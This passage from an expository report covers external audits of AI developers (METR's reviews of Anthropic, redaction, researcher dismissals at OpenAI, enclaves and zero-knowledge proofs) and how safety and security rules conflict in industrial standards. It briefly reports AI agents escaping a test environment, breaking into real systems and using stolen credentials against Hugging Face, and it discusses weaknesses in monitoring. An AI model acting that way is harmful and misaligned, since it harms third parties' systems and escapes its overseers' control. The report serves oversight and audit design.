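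A second review concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Part of the report argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

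METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but its main reason was limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also came to think, from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Those examples changed the evaluator's opinion of how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models, which the report describes in an appendix. The monitoring matters to the argument because the report claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misalignment. A reader of the public version would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring. There may have been a good security reason to withhold the examples, because a description of what a monitor missed can help someone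 evade it.

A third project gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

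METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public cannot check most of the reasoning. The assessment reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

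The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust the conclusion, but readers still have to trust METR, and experts who disagree about the hidden evidence cannot settle the matter in public.

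*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of a public report can miss. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the ratio, because it would help a competitor much less than a training method would.

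The difference affected how concerned people should be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Preparing material for an audit can also uncover a problem before the auditor reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth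 incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

When auditors work inside a company, employees have to decide what to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

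ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

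The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

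OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because a researcher might honestly consider a document safe to send to an auditor while the company's security staff consider it a trade secret.

Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate before answering an auditor's questions. The researchers said they feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with the auditor in advance which kinds of document staff may share, and by naming someone who must decide doubtful cases within a day or two. An employee who follows that procedure would be protected if the company later regrets a disclosure. The procedure works less well when a document shows misconduct by the person deciding.

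### Auditors for six companies

More companies will soon have to make such arrangements. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

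Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The reported commitments also do not specify how much access auditors will get, so a company could hire an auditor, allow only black-box tests and still keep its promise.

The company also chooses its auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, and US law addresses it with rules on auditors' independence and a public board that sets common standards. Casper and colleagues see these rules, along with confidentiality clauses and training, as a model for AI. Such rules would also help keep the company's information secret, because an audit firm that could lose its right to audit has a strong reason to prevent leaks.

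### Redacted crash reports

Carmakers give their regulator some safety information that the public cannot see. Since 2021, the US road-safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash.

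Tesla has often used this option. *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 to obtain the withheld details. In 2025, Tesla asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software works.

That may be true, but safety researchers would want the same information. Without version numbers, nobody outside the agency and the company can see whether crashes became more common after an update. NHTSA can see this and act on it, but the redactions prevent others from checking whether it should have acted sooner. The agency could publish crash counts with coded version labels, such as A and B, to show whether one version was worse, but competitors could probably work out the real versions from the dates.

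### Reviewing a model on the developer's premises

Developers can let auditors examine a model without giving them a copy. In an on-site review, auditors use the developer's computers in a secure room, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections of nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

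This suits open-ended investigations, because an auditor who finds something odd can follow it up. It also takes a lot of skilled work. At the pace of METR's assessment, reviewing six companies twice a year would take about 330 person-weeks, or more than six people working all year without a vacation. The auditors may also remember secrets after they leave, and the public still has to trust their account of what they saw.

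Remote access is cheaper. In one design, the developer gives auditors a mock version of the model and its data. The auditors write their tests with full access to the mock version, and the developer runs the tests on the real model and data. The auditors never receive the weights, but the test results may reveal them. For example, if a test returns a neuron's activity as 0.3 and that activity multiplied by a weight as 0.6, the auditor can divide 0.6 by 0.3 and learn that the weight is 2.

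Banning the sharing of weights is therefore not enough to keep a model secret. Casper and colleagues add that a ban is not always necessary, since a small sample of weights would be of little use to a thief. They suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the objection.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It could let an auditor test a secret model with secret questions.

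1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program, and each can inspect its code.
2. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions.
3. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement that contains the program's hash, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Both sides check that the hash matches the agreed program, then send their decryption keys to the enclave.
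5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the share of correct answers.

Because the developer never sees the questions, it cannot train the model on them. Protection of this kind slows the model only a little on suitable hardware. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that it slowed most language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed large models.

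The signed statement is only as reliable as the chip, and the developer often has the best opportunity to tamper with the chip because it owns the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the keys for signing such statements. A developer with those keys could forge a result. The auditor could insist on a machine in a third party's data center, but the developer would then have to trust that party with its encrypted weights.

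An enclave also cannot show that the model it tested is the one customers use. The program could release a hash of the weights along with the score, and the developer's public service could run in a second enclave that reports the same hash. Without the second enclave, a developer could submit a cautious version of its model and sell a different one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It replaces trust in a chip with mathematics.

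1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, like the sealed envelope in the heartbeat scheme. The weights can no longer change without detection.
2. The auditor sends an input.
3. The developer returns the model's output, with a proof that the committed weights produce that output for that input.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less computation than producing it.

The proof expresses the model's calculation as claims that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is a million and the check uses a point chosen at random from 10^76 possibilities, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10^70 chance of passing. Random numbers added to the calculation hide the weights.

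Producing the proofs is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test questions would take about 104 days on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per question. Proofs for a small tumor detector would take much less time, and faster methods or more machines would shorten the wait for models of any size.

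A proof also covers only the calculation. Suppose a vendor proves that its detector gave the right answer for 9,900 of 10,000 scans. If the scans were in the training data, as they might have been, the result would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on new patients. To rule this out, the vendor would have to provide a commitment to the training data and a proof of how it trained the model, which is a much larger calculation. The auditor can avoid this by using new scans, but the vendor runs the model and therefore sees them, so the next audit will need different ones.

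Enclaves and proofs work best for tests that people can write down in advance. They could confirm that a detector meets an agreed accuracy for each type of tumor, but they would not have led anyone to notice the missed transcripts at Anthropic. Retraining changes the hash, so a certificate for the old weights no longer applies. An auditor could use enclaves or proofs to repeat fixed tests after each update, and reserve on-site visits for results that look wrong.

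## Fixed rules of precedence between safety and security

An audit can reveal that a safety measure and a security measure conflict, but someone still has to decide which one gives way, sometimes quickly. Suppose monitoring software at a chemical plant warns that an intruder may control one of the plant's computers. Disconnecting the computer would keep the intruder out of the rest of the network, but the operator uses it to watch the pressure in a reactor. With a precedence rule, the operator knows in advance which requirement prevails.

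In Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), Ian Verhappen argues that every organization needs such a default, because no risk assessment foresees every conflict. He describes three options, of which he would choose "safety first". This option relies on the network's internal barriers to contain the problem. "Security first" relies on the plant's safety system to protect people, though this would probably cause an unplanned shutdown. The third option is to notify the operator and switch to manual control.

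### Strict precedence, conditional precedence and balancing

Under strict precedence for safety, engineers always choose the option with the least physical risk and consider security only when two options are equally safe. Under conditional precedence, safety prevails only if a stated condition holds, such as the function being on an agreed list. In case-by-case balancing, engineers compare the losses each time instead of following a fixed rule.

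Strict precedence is the easiest rule to apply under pressure, but it gives security no weight even when the difference in safety is tiny. Suppose rounding a tumor detector's scores raises the expected number of missed tumors from 100 to 100.01 per million scans and halves the chance that a competitor copies the model. Strict precedence forbids the rounding. Balancing safety against security might allow it, but someone would have to decide how many copied models are as bad as one missed tumor, and the vendor and the hospital would probably disagree. A conditional rule could avoid that question by protecting safety only against losses above a certain size.

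### The rule in IEC 62443

The clearest written rule is in IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), the European edition of part 3-3 of the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. Under this rule, security measures must not harm a control system's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions are those the plant needs to maintain health, safety, the environment or the availability of its equipment, including the automatic shutdown that prevents an explosion and the operator's ability to see and control the process.

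The exception for risk assessments allows a plant to accept a security measure that could halt production, but not one that removes protection against injury or environmental damage. The rule is therefore close to strict for such protection.

A synopsis of the same standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), counts emergency procedures as essential. It says a security action may sometimes temporarily interrupt a non-essential service, such as engineering support in some plants. It also warns that security measures from office computing can often interrupt essential services.

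The table shows what the rule means in practice.

| Situation | Danger | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks for a login | An operator forgets the password in an emergency | The operator can start the safety function without it |
| Accounts lock after several wrong passwords | An attacker types wrong passwords to lock the operator out | Accounts that essential functions need never lock |
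| A firewall breaks and blocks all traffic | The plant loses contact with outside computers | Essential functions keep working without the connection |
| An attacker floods the network with messages | An alarm signal arrives too late | The safety function still acts |

The last requirement does more than limit security measures. Engineers also have to add security, perhaps a separate cable, to protect the safety function from an attacker's flood of messages. The firewall requirement affects where a learned component can run. If a plant's gas-leak detector sends its readings to a model in a distant data center, a firewall that blocks traffic cuts the detector off from the model. A detector that provides an essential function therefore needs a copy of the model inside the plant, where the copy may be easier to steal.

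*Support for Essential Functions* (2026), a specification from the EU's rail research partnership, EU-Rail, applies the idea to individual requirements. It identifies 15 security requirements that can reduce availability and pairs each with at least one mitigation, but the mitigations vary in strength. If a screen locks while staff need it to control an essential service, a supervisor can override the lock for a set time, provided one is there. If a component refuses a connection because somebody entered the wrong network address, the mitigation is staff training, which makes the mistake rarer but does not restore the connection.

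Some requirements in the specification resemble a fail-secure lock. For example, a component must refuse a new connection if it cannot check whether the other side's digital certificate is still valid. The mitigation is a process for revoking certificates within a set time. This helps with planned changes, but it is less clear how it would help if the service that provides certificate status failed.

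### The 2026 draft and the meaning of "essential"

A draft amendment to IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019), part 4-2 of the series, would change how the rule applies to individual components. CENELEC, a European standards body, circulated the draft in March 2026, and the comment period closed on 5 June. Under the 2019 text, manufacturers must follow the constraints in part 3-3. Under the draft, a component must respect constraints related to a system's essential functions if the supplier's stated intended use includes integration into a system. The draft cites part 3-3 only as an example of such constraints.

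This gives the supplier more influence over when the rule applies. Suppose a supplier sells a camera that counts people as a stand-alone product, and a factory connects it to a machine so that the machine stops when someone comes near. The camera now has a safety role that the supplier did not foresee, and the factory cannot assume that the camera's security features are compatible with that role.

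The draft also deletes a constraint on least privilege, the principle that users get only the permissions they need. CENELEC wants the European Commission to be able to cite the amended standard under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers who follow a cited standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, so the wording on essential functions could matter more than it does now.

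The rule also depends on what people count as essential. Huehn, in *Terminology in IEC 62443*, reports that people in discussions regularly confuse a product's essential functions with whatever customers buy it for. Huehn suspects that essential functions are rarer than many people believe, but is very uncertain about this. A draft of part 1-1 adds a chapter on essential functions, but Huehn thinks it clarifies little.

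*CIP IEC-62443-4-2 CIP Essential function and verification details* (Kumar, 2025), a document on testing a Linux platform, defines an essential function as a business function between "mission-critical and important" and gives payroll as a possible example. Under this definition, a security team might need a risk assessment before locking a suspicious payroll account. As more functions count as essential, the security team has less freedom to act and the rule has less to do with safety.

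### Assuming that security works

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), also called IEC TR 63069, offers guidance on using IEC 62443 together with IEC 61508, the main standard on functional safety. Its central concept is the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security countermeasures "are in place and effective". Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, summarized the resulting procedure on a mailing list for safety engineers:

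1. Security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures.
2. Those countermeasures define the security environment.
3. Safety engineers analyze the hazards on the assumption that security holds.
4. The team develops the system from that analysis.

This lets each group work within its own expertise. But Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objects that the procedure doesn't require anyone to check that the countermeasures are complete, and calls the untested assumption "inappropriately rash". Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, adds that the definition does not help anyone build such an environment or prove that they have one.

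A small calculation shows how much the assumption can hide. Suppose a shutdown system fails by chance on one in 1,000 occasions when the plant needs it, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has disabled it by then. The real failure rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011,

or 11 times the figure in the safety analysis.

Separating the two groups also makes conflicts harder to notice. Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, asks how security engineers would know which countermeasures harm safety if the safety engineers are ignoring security. Ladkin makes a similar point with an airport terminal, which should stay open all night to keep its vending machines available but should open only when guards are on duty to keep it secure. Two teams working separately can each produce sound requirements without anyone comparing them. The guidance does give conflicts some attention, in a clause on trade-off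 analysis.

Both critics repeated their objections at a conference the following year. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the concept overly strong, and Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, called the guidance misleading. One defense is that safety engineers cannot analyze every possible attack themselves and have to assume something about security. The assumption is more reasonable if they state which threats it covers. Ladkin prefers a definition from the European standards body ETSI because it lists the threats and the likely attackers. A safety engineer can then see if a threat is missing.

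For a learned component, the list would have to include attacks that do not go through the computer network, such as a sticker on a stop sign, which no firewall or password can prevent.

Under IEC PAS 63325, the withdrawn specification that defined conflict only by missed safety targets, engineers must instead resolve conflicts between measures by finding a design compromise that keeps the risk tolerable. The specification has no rule for whether safety or security gives way when several compromises meet that minimum. Its procedure for changes does favor safety. Staff must confirm that a security patch will not harm the safety function. If a patch has to wait, they track the weakness and look for other protections that leave safety intact, but the system may stay open to attack in the meantime.

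The nuclear industry has its own standard for coordinating safety and cybersecurity, IEC 62859. It aims to avoid conflicts between the two when engineers add cybersecurity to control systems that already have an architecture tailored to safety. Designing for safety first favors safety even without an explicit ranking, because changing the architecture later to accommodate a security measure may be very expensive.

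### The argument for safety first

The usual argument for putting safety before security is that bodily harm is worse than the loss of data, that a safety function acts on true information, and that a security loss does not itself injure anyone. If all of this is true, letting the safety function act prevents an injury and, at worst, some data is lost.

The claim about bodily harm is the strongest, because a company can compensate a customer for a copied model but not a patient who has died. But security failures can cause bodily harm too, as when a leaked address helps a violent former partner find someone. The claim also leaves out probability, and a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury may matter less than the near-certain exposure of a million medical records.

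The claim about true information fails when an attacker can trigger the safety function, as with the faked fires that open a building's doors and the faked burglaries that lock them. Giving safety precedence then makes the attack more reliable. If no login, firewall or overloaded network is allowed to prevent a shutdown, an attacker who can fake a dangerous pressure reading can be sure the plant will shut down.

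Attackers can also tamper with the safety system itself. According to ISA's *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, Triton, in 2017, was the first publicly known malware aimed at safety instrumented systems, the separate controllers that bring a plant to a safe state. The attackers exploited a lack of clear standards requiring barriers between networks. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) conclude in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* that such systems need security measures because an attack can invalidate the argument that they are safe. Triton is also a problem for Verhappen's "security first" option, which relies on the safety system to protect people while staff deal with the intruder.

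The claim that security losses do not injure anyone is least convincing for a fleet of connected machines. Suppose a company has 10,000 robotaxis, and rescue crews sometimes need to release a car's brakes to push it off someone. If the cars accept this command by radio without a login, crews work faster and save one extra life a year. But there is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker sends the command to the whole fleet while it is moving and kills 200 people. That is an expected two deaths a year, so requiring a login would prevent more deaths than it causes. Both choices would lead to the same number of expected deaths if the chance of the attack were 0.5%.

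A rule that favors the requirement labeled "safety" would choose the open command and cause, on average, one more death a year. Defenders of safety first can reply that the rule should favor preventing physical harm, whatever its cause. This is a better rule, and it would allow the login. But the company now has to estimate how likely the attack is, which is difficult, and the rule no longer gives the night operator an immediate answer. The company is mostly back to weighing risks against each other, except that data losses count only when the risks of physical harm are equal.

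### Precedence only for functions with a protected trigger

Another reply is to give precedence only to safety functions that an attacker cannot easily trigger. A shutdown that requires both a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor to detect danger might get precedence, but one that any radio message can trigger would not.

This condition is sensible, but it can move the conflict to the reading that triggers the shutdown. To block forged readings, engineers might make the shutdown system accept only readings with a valid digital signature. If the sensor's certificate has expired when a real leak occurs, the system rejects a true warning. Someone must still decide whether the signature check or the shutdown has precedence.

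The condition also gives the wrong result for an emergency stop button if "protected" means that the machine checks who is pressing it. Anyone can safely be allowed to press the button because a false press does little damage. The harm an attacker can do with the trigger therefore matters, as does how easily they can use it.

Let p be the probability that a trigger is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and W the harm from a false one at the worst moment an attacker could choose. Obeying the trigger without further checks is justified when

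p × H > (1 − p) × W.

If H is 1,000 and W is 10, obeying is better when at least about 1% of triggers are genuine. If W is 500, more than a third must be genuine. Reducing W can therefore help as much as authenticating triggers, without the risk of rejecting a real alarm. A plant could, for example, cool a reactor in stages, if the hazard allows it, instead of cutting everything off at once.

For a learned component, reducing W may be the only practical choice. A signature on a camera image cannot prove that the scene was genuine, and anyone can make a car brake by stepping in front of it. If precedence required a trigger that nobody could fake, camera-based automatic braking would never qualify, even though it prevents deaths.

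### Whether a learned component can provide an essential function

The definition of an essential function does not depend on the technology that performs it. Stopping a metal press when a worker's hand is inside is essential whether a light beam or a neural network detects the hand. It is difficult, however, to show that a security measure does not impair the function.

An engineer can test a light beam by breaking it while the security software is running and checking that the press stops in time. A neural network is harder to test because it can work for some hands and fail for others, and nobody can list every image it should recognize. Suppose a filter that removes suspicious patterns from the images lowers the share of hands the network detects from 99.0% to 98.6%. Engineers have to decide how large a drop counts as harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting this one at the usual level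 of statistical significance, they would need about 12,000 test images with the filter and another 12,000 without it. They would need fewer if they used the same images both times, but in either case the result holds only for hands and gloves like those in the test.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods to supply the missing evidence. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A large neural network that recognizes hands is probably not in Class I, so its manufacturer would need evidence beyond what the existing standards describe.

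The report also covers using conventional safety functions to supervise equipment that AI controls. In the factory, a light beam could stop the press, while the neural network only slows it when a hand comes near. The beam is then the essential function, and the security team has more freedom to filter the network's images or restrict access to the network. The beam also protects the worker if someone fools the network.

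A self-driving car has no such simple substitute for detecting pedestrians. Radar can detect an obstacle but may not distinguish a child from a trash can, and a car that braked hard for both would cause other accidents. So the pedestrian detector is necessary for safety, even though nobody can fully specify its correct behavior.

A narrower precedence rule could still protect the detector. Engineers can specify that no security measure may cut the detector's power, delay its images by more than a few milliseconds or block its access to the brakes, and they can test these limits as they would for a conventional component. The rule would not cover measures that change the detector's input images or how it classifies them, such as image filters and retraining against attacks. Engineers would have to compare the benefits and harms of those measures for each version of the model.

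## Methods for finding conflicts and choosing a compromise

When no fixed rule settles a conflict, engineers have to find it, compare the possible compromises and choose one. Most published methods for analyzing safety and security together offer little help with this. In *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2020) reviewed 68 such methods and found that 49 do not address conflict resolution, 16 do and three do so partly. Their test for addressing conflict resolution was lenient, because a method could pass by helping people identify and study conflicts. Few of the papers reported any validation.

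Later surveys found similar gaps. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues report that Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen modeling methods in 2021 and found no large case studies for any of them. According to *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), Nicoletti and colleagues found no metric designed for interactions between safety and security in their 2023 survey. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, reports that the field is growing rapidly. But researchers study how security affects safety much more often than how safety affects security, so they may overlook cases like the car that unlocked when a thief jumped on its roof.

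In a 2018 survey of European automotive organizations, Huber and colleagues found that most did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other, although they generally understood how the two fields differ. Practice may have improved since then, because ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity in cars, requires organizations to set up communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety.

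### TOMSAC's meetings and matrices

In TOMSAC, a method by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues for managing trade-offs in cars, the safety, security and development teams keep their own procedures but compare results at seven "synchronization points".

1. The teams agree on roles, schedules and the regulations they will follow.
2. They compare their goals and check that these cover everything in the vehicle that needs protection.
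3. They compare requirements and measures for the vehicle as a whole.
4. They repeat the comparison for the detailed system design.
5. They compare the requirements that apply to the same piece of hardware or software.
6. They review the detailed design together.
7. They agree on requirements for production, operation, maintenance and disposal.

Most of the comparisons use matrices, 26 in all. In the matrices for measures, each row is a requirement and each column is a measure. O means the measure contributes to the requirement, C means it is a condition for meeting the requirement, and X means it may violate the requirement. This invented example concerns a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and follow a leader's radio messages.

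| Requirement | Check that each message is authentic | Add a second radio |
|---|---|---|
| Followers brake in time (safety) | X: the check takes time | O: messages still arrive if one radio fails |
| Nobody can forge the leader's messages (security) | C: followers cannot otherwise recognize a forgery | X: attackers have another radio to attack |

The safety team marks how the security measures affect safety requirements, and the security team does the reverse. Each team therefore checks the measures that might violate its own requirements before the two meet to discuss the results.

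If the teams find an X, they can use tables from the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework (CRAF), which Asplund and colleagues published in 2019. CRAF supplies a ready-made mapping between security and safety properties of data. One table covers security measures that may harm safety, another covers safety measures that may harm security, and a third compares alternative solutions. The teams then have to agree on a solution that leaves an acceptable level of risk.

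Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tried TOMSAC on a platoon, using a spreadsheet tool they had built. It identified radio communication as one of the main points of conflict, because encryption delays messages, which could delay braking. They suggest faster hardware or lighter encryption. They also suggest sending safety-critical data immediately and applying more thorough security to the rest. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash would forge the safety-critical messages, so this could leave the most dangerous messages with the weakest protection.

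The case is an illustration and includes no measured delay. At 25 meters per second, a follower travels 5 centimeters in 2 milliseconds and 5 meters in 200 milliseconds, so the conflict could be trivial or deadly depending on the delay. The case also does not test whether teams that use TOMSAC find more conflicts or choose better compromises than teams that just meet and talk.

### Separate analyses or a single one

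Safety and security teams could instead carry out a joint analysis. Kavallieratos and colleagues observe that unified methods tend to produce fewer conflicts, while separate but linked analyses tend to be more thorough. A low number of conflicts may therefore mean that a joint analysis missed some.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, also favor having the safety and security teams work separately, with synchronization points. Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework has the teams link two arguments, one that the system is safe enough and one that it is secure enough, rather than compare lists of goals, requirements and measures as in TOMSAC. Both arguments follow the same principles, for example that a team's confidence should match how much the software contributes to the system's risk. If a new patch weakens a step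 in the safety argument, the structure should help the safety team see which conclusions are affected.

The framework accounts for the fact that security teams are often small, a practical problem that a matrix may not show. A security engineer who serves five projects may be unable to attend every meeting. The paper sets out principles but leaves much of the practical detail open, so its framework is harder to apply directly than TOMSAC.

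### Searching for conflicts by computer

With 100 requirements and 100 measures, the teams would have to fill in a matrix of 10,000 cells. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) describes a simple way to narrow the search by using software to find requirements that mention the same signal. For example, one requirement might be that the door must unlock in a fire, and another that it must stay locked at night. Both mention the door-lock signal, so the software reports the pair as a possible conflict, and a person decides whether it is real.

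In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues use software to compare constraints by who acts, what the action is, whether it must or must not happen, and under what conditions. They tested this on a bank's revolving door with 12 safety constraints and 10 security constraints. The software detected a conflict between a rule that the guard must unlock the door in an emergency and a rule that the door must never unlock in one. They proposed building separate doors for entry and exit and unlocking only the exit. This removes the contradiction, but firefighters may need to use the entrance.

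Some apparent conflicts arise because requirements specify a mechanism too early. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) cites advice to state what protection a system must provide but not how, so that engineers can choose a solution such as the door with a push bar.

Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, find conflicts by scoring states for safety and security. Engineers write rules describing safe, unsafe, secure and insecure states. A state's safety score is the number of safe-state rules it matches minus the number of unsafe-state rules, and its security score is calculated the same way from the secure-state and insecure-state rules. A change causes a conflict if one score rises and the other falls.

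One example is an invented pipeline with a pump and a valve, each with its own controller. If pressure becomes abnormal, a control center normally shuts off both. If an attacker jams the link to the control center, the pump's controller can still signal the valve's controller to close the valve. Engineers then patch a weakness in the link between the two controllers, and the patch accidentally blocks that link. The security score rises from −3 to −2, while the safety score falls from 1 to 0.

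The method correctly detects the conflict, but the scores make a small gain in security look as large as the loss of the pipeline's last automatic shutdown. The scores also depend on how many rules the engineers happened to write. Li and Hankin planned to add weights and a way to resolve conflicts in later work.

### Cyber LOPA: reliability and attacks in one calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a common way to work out how reliable a plant's safety system must be. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply this by the probability that all the existing protections fail. If the result exceeds a target, they add a safety system reliable enough to meet it. This calculation is valid only if the protections fail independently, but an attacker who takes over the control system may be able to reach the safety system through the data link between the two systems.

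Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, add such attacks to the calculation. Let a be the probability that an attacker disables the safety system directly, and b the probability that an attacker who controls the control system gets from there into the safety system. For an overflow in their test reactor, with a target of at most one in a million years, the safety system's probability of ordinary failure must not exceed

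(1 − 149a − 7.6b(1 − a)) / (117(1 − a) − 7.6b(1 − a)).

| Direct attack (a) | Attack through the control system (b) | The safety system may fail at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | 113 demands |
| 0 | 0 | 117 demands |
| 0.3% | 4.26% | 500 demands |
| 0.4% | 3% | About 650 demands |
| 0.4% | 4.26% | About 1,400 demands |
| Above about 0.67% | Any value | No failure rate is low enough |

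The last row shows that above a certain risk of attack, more reliable hardware cannot make the plant safe enough, so engineers have to improve its security.

Using the values in between requires more precision than anyone has. Raising a from 0.3% to 0.4% while b stays at 4.26% nearly triples the required reliability. Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities partly on their own attempts to break into the system, and they acknowledge that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. They advise engineers to keep the design well away from the region where the required reliability rises steeply.

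Engineers can use Cyber LOPA to determine how much reliability and security a plant needs together, but the method does not identify measures that improve one and weaken the other. If encryption slowed the emergency shutdown, engineers would have to notice this and raise the failure probability themselves. The method also leaves out information theft, so it cannot be used to compare the harm from an injury with the harm from a copied model.

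### SAFT-GT: reassessing risk while the system runs

A compromise can become outdated when somebody discovers a new weakness. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) used a small drone to test SAFT-GT, a set of tools that recalculates risk during operation. A safety expert first draws a tree of the faults that could make the drone fly into a person. The tools identify the software on the drone, look up its known weaknesses in public databases and add the matching attacks to the tree. They then calculate the average time until a collision. If the risk rises, the control software could, for example, send the drone home.

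In the test, the tools found 77 relevant weaknesses, and the largest tree had 1,845 nodes. Pekaric and colleagues derive attack rates from a public score for the probability that somebody will exploit a weakness. They treat a score of 10% as a 10% chance within 30 days, or one attack every 285 days on average. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, not attacks on this drone, so they recommend looking only at whether the average time rises or falls. A longer time means less risk, although one sentence in the paper appears to state the reverse.

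Seven researchers rated the approach at a workshop. Six considered it relevant overall, but six were neutral about whether it could be applied in practice. One was skeptical about relying on the calculated figures because many attacks never enter public records.

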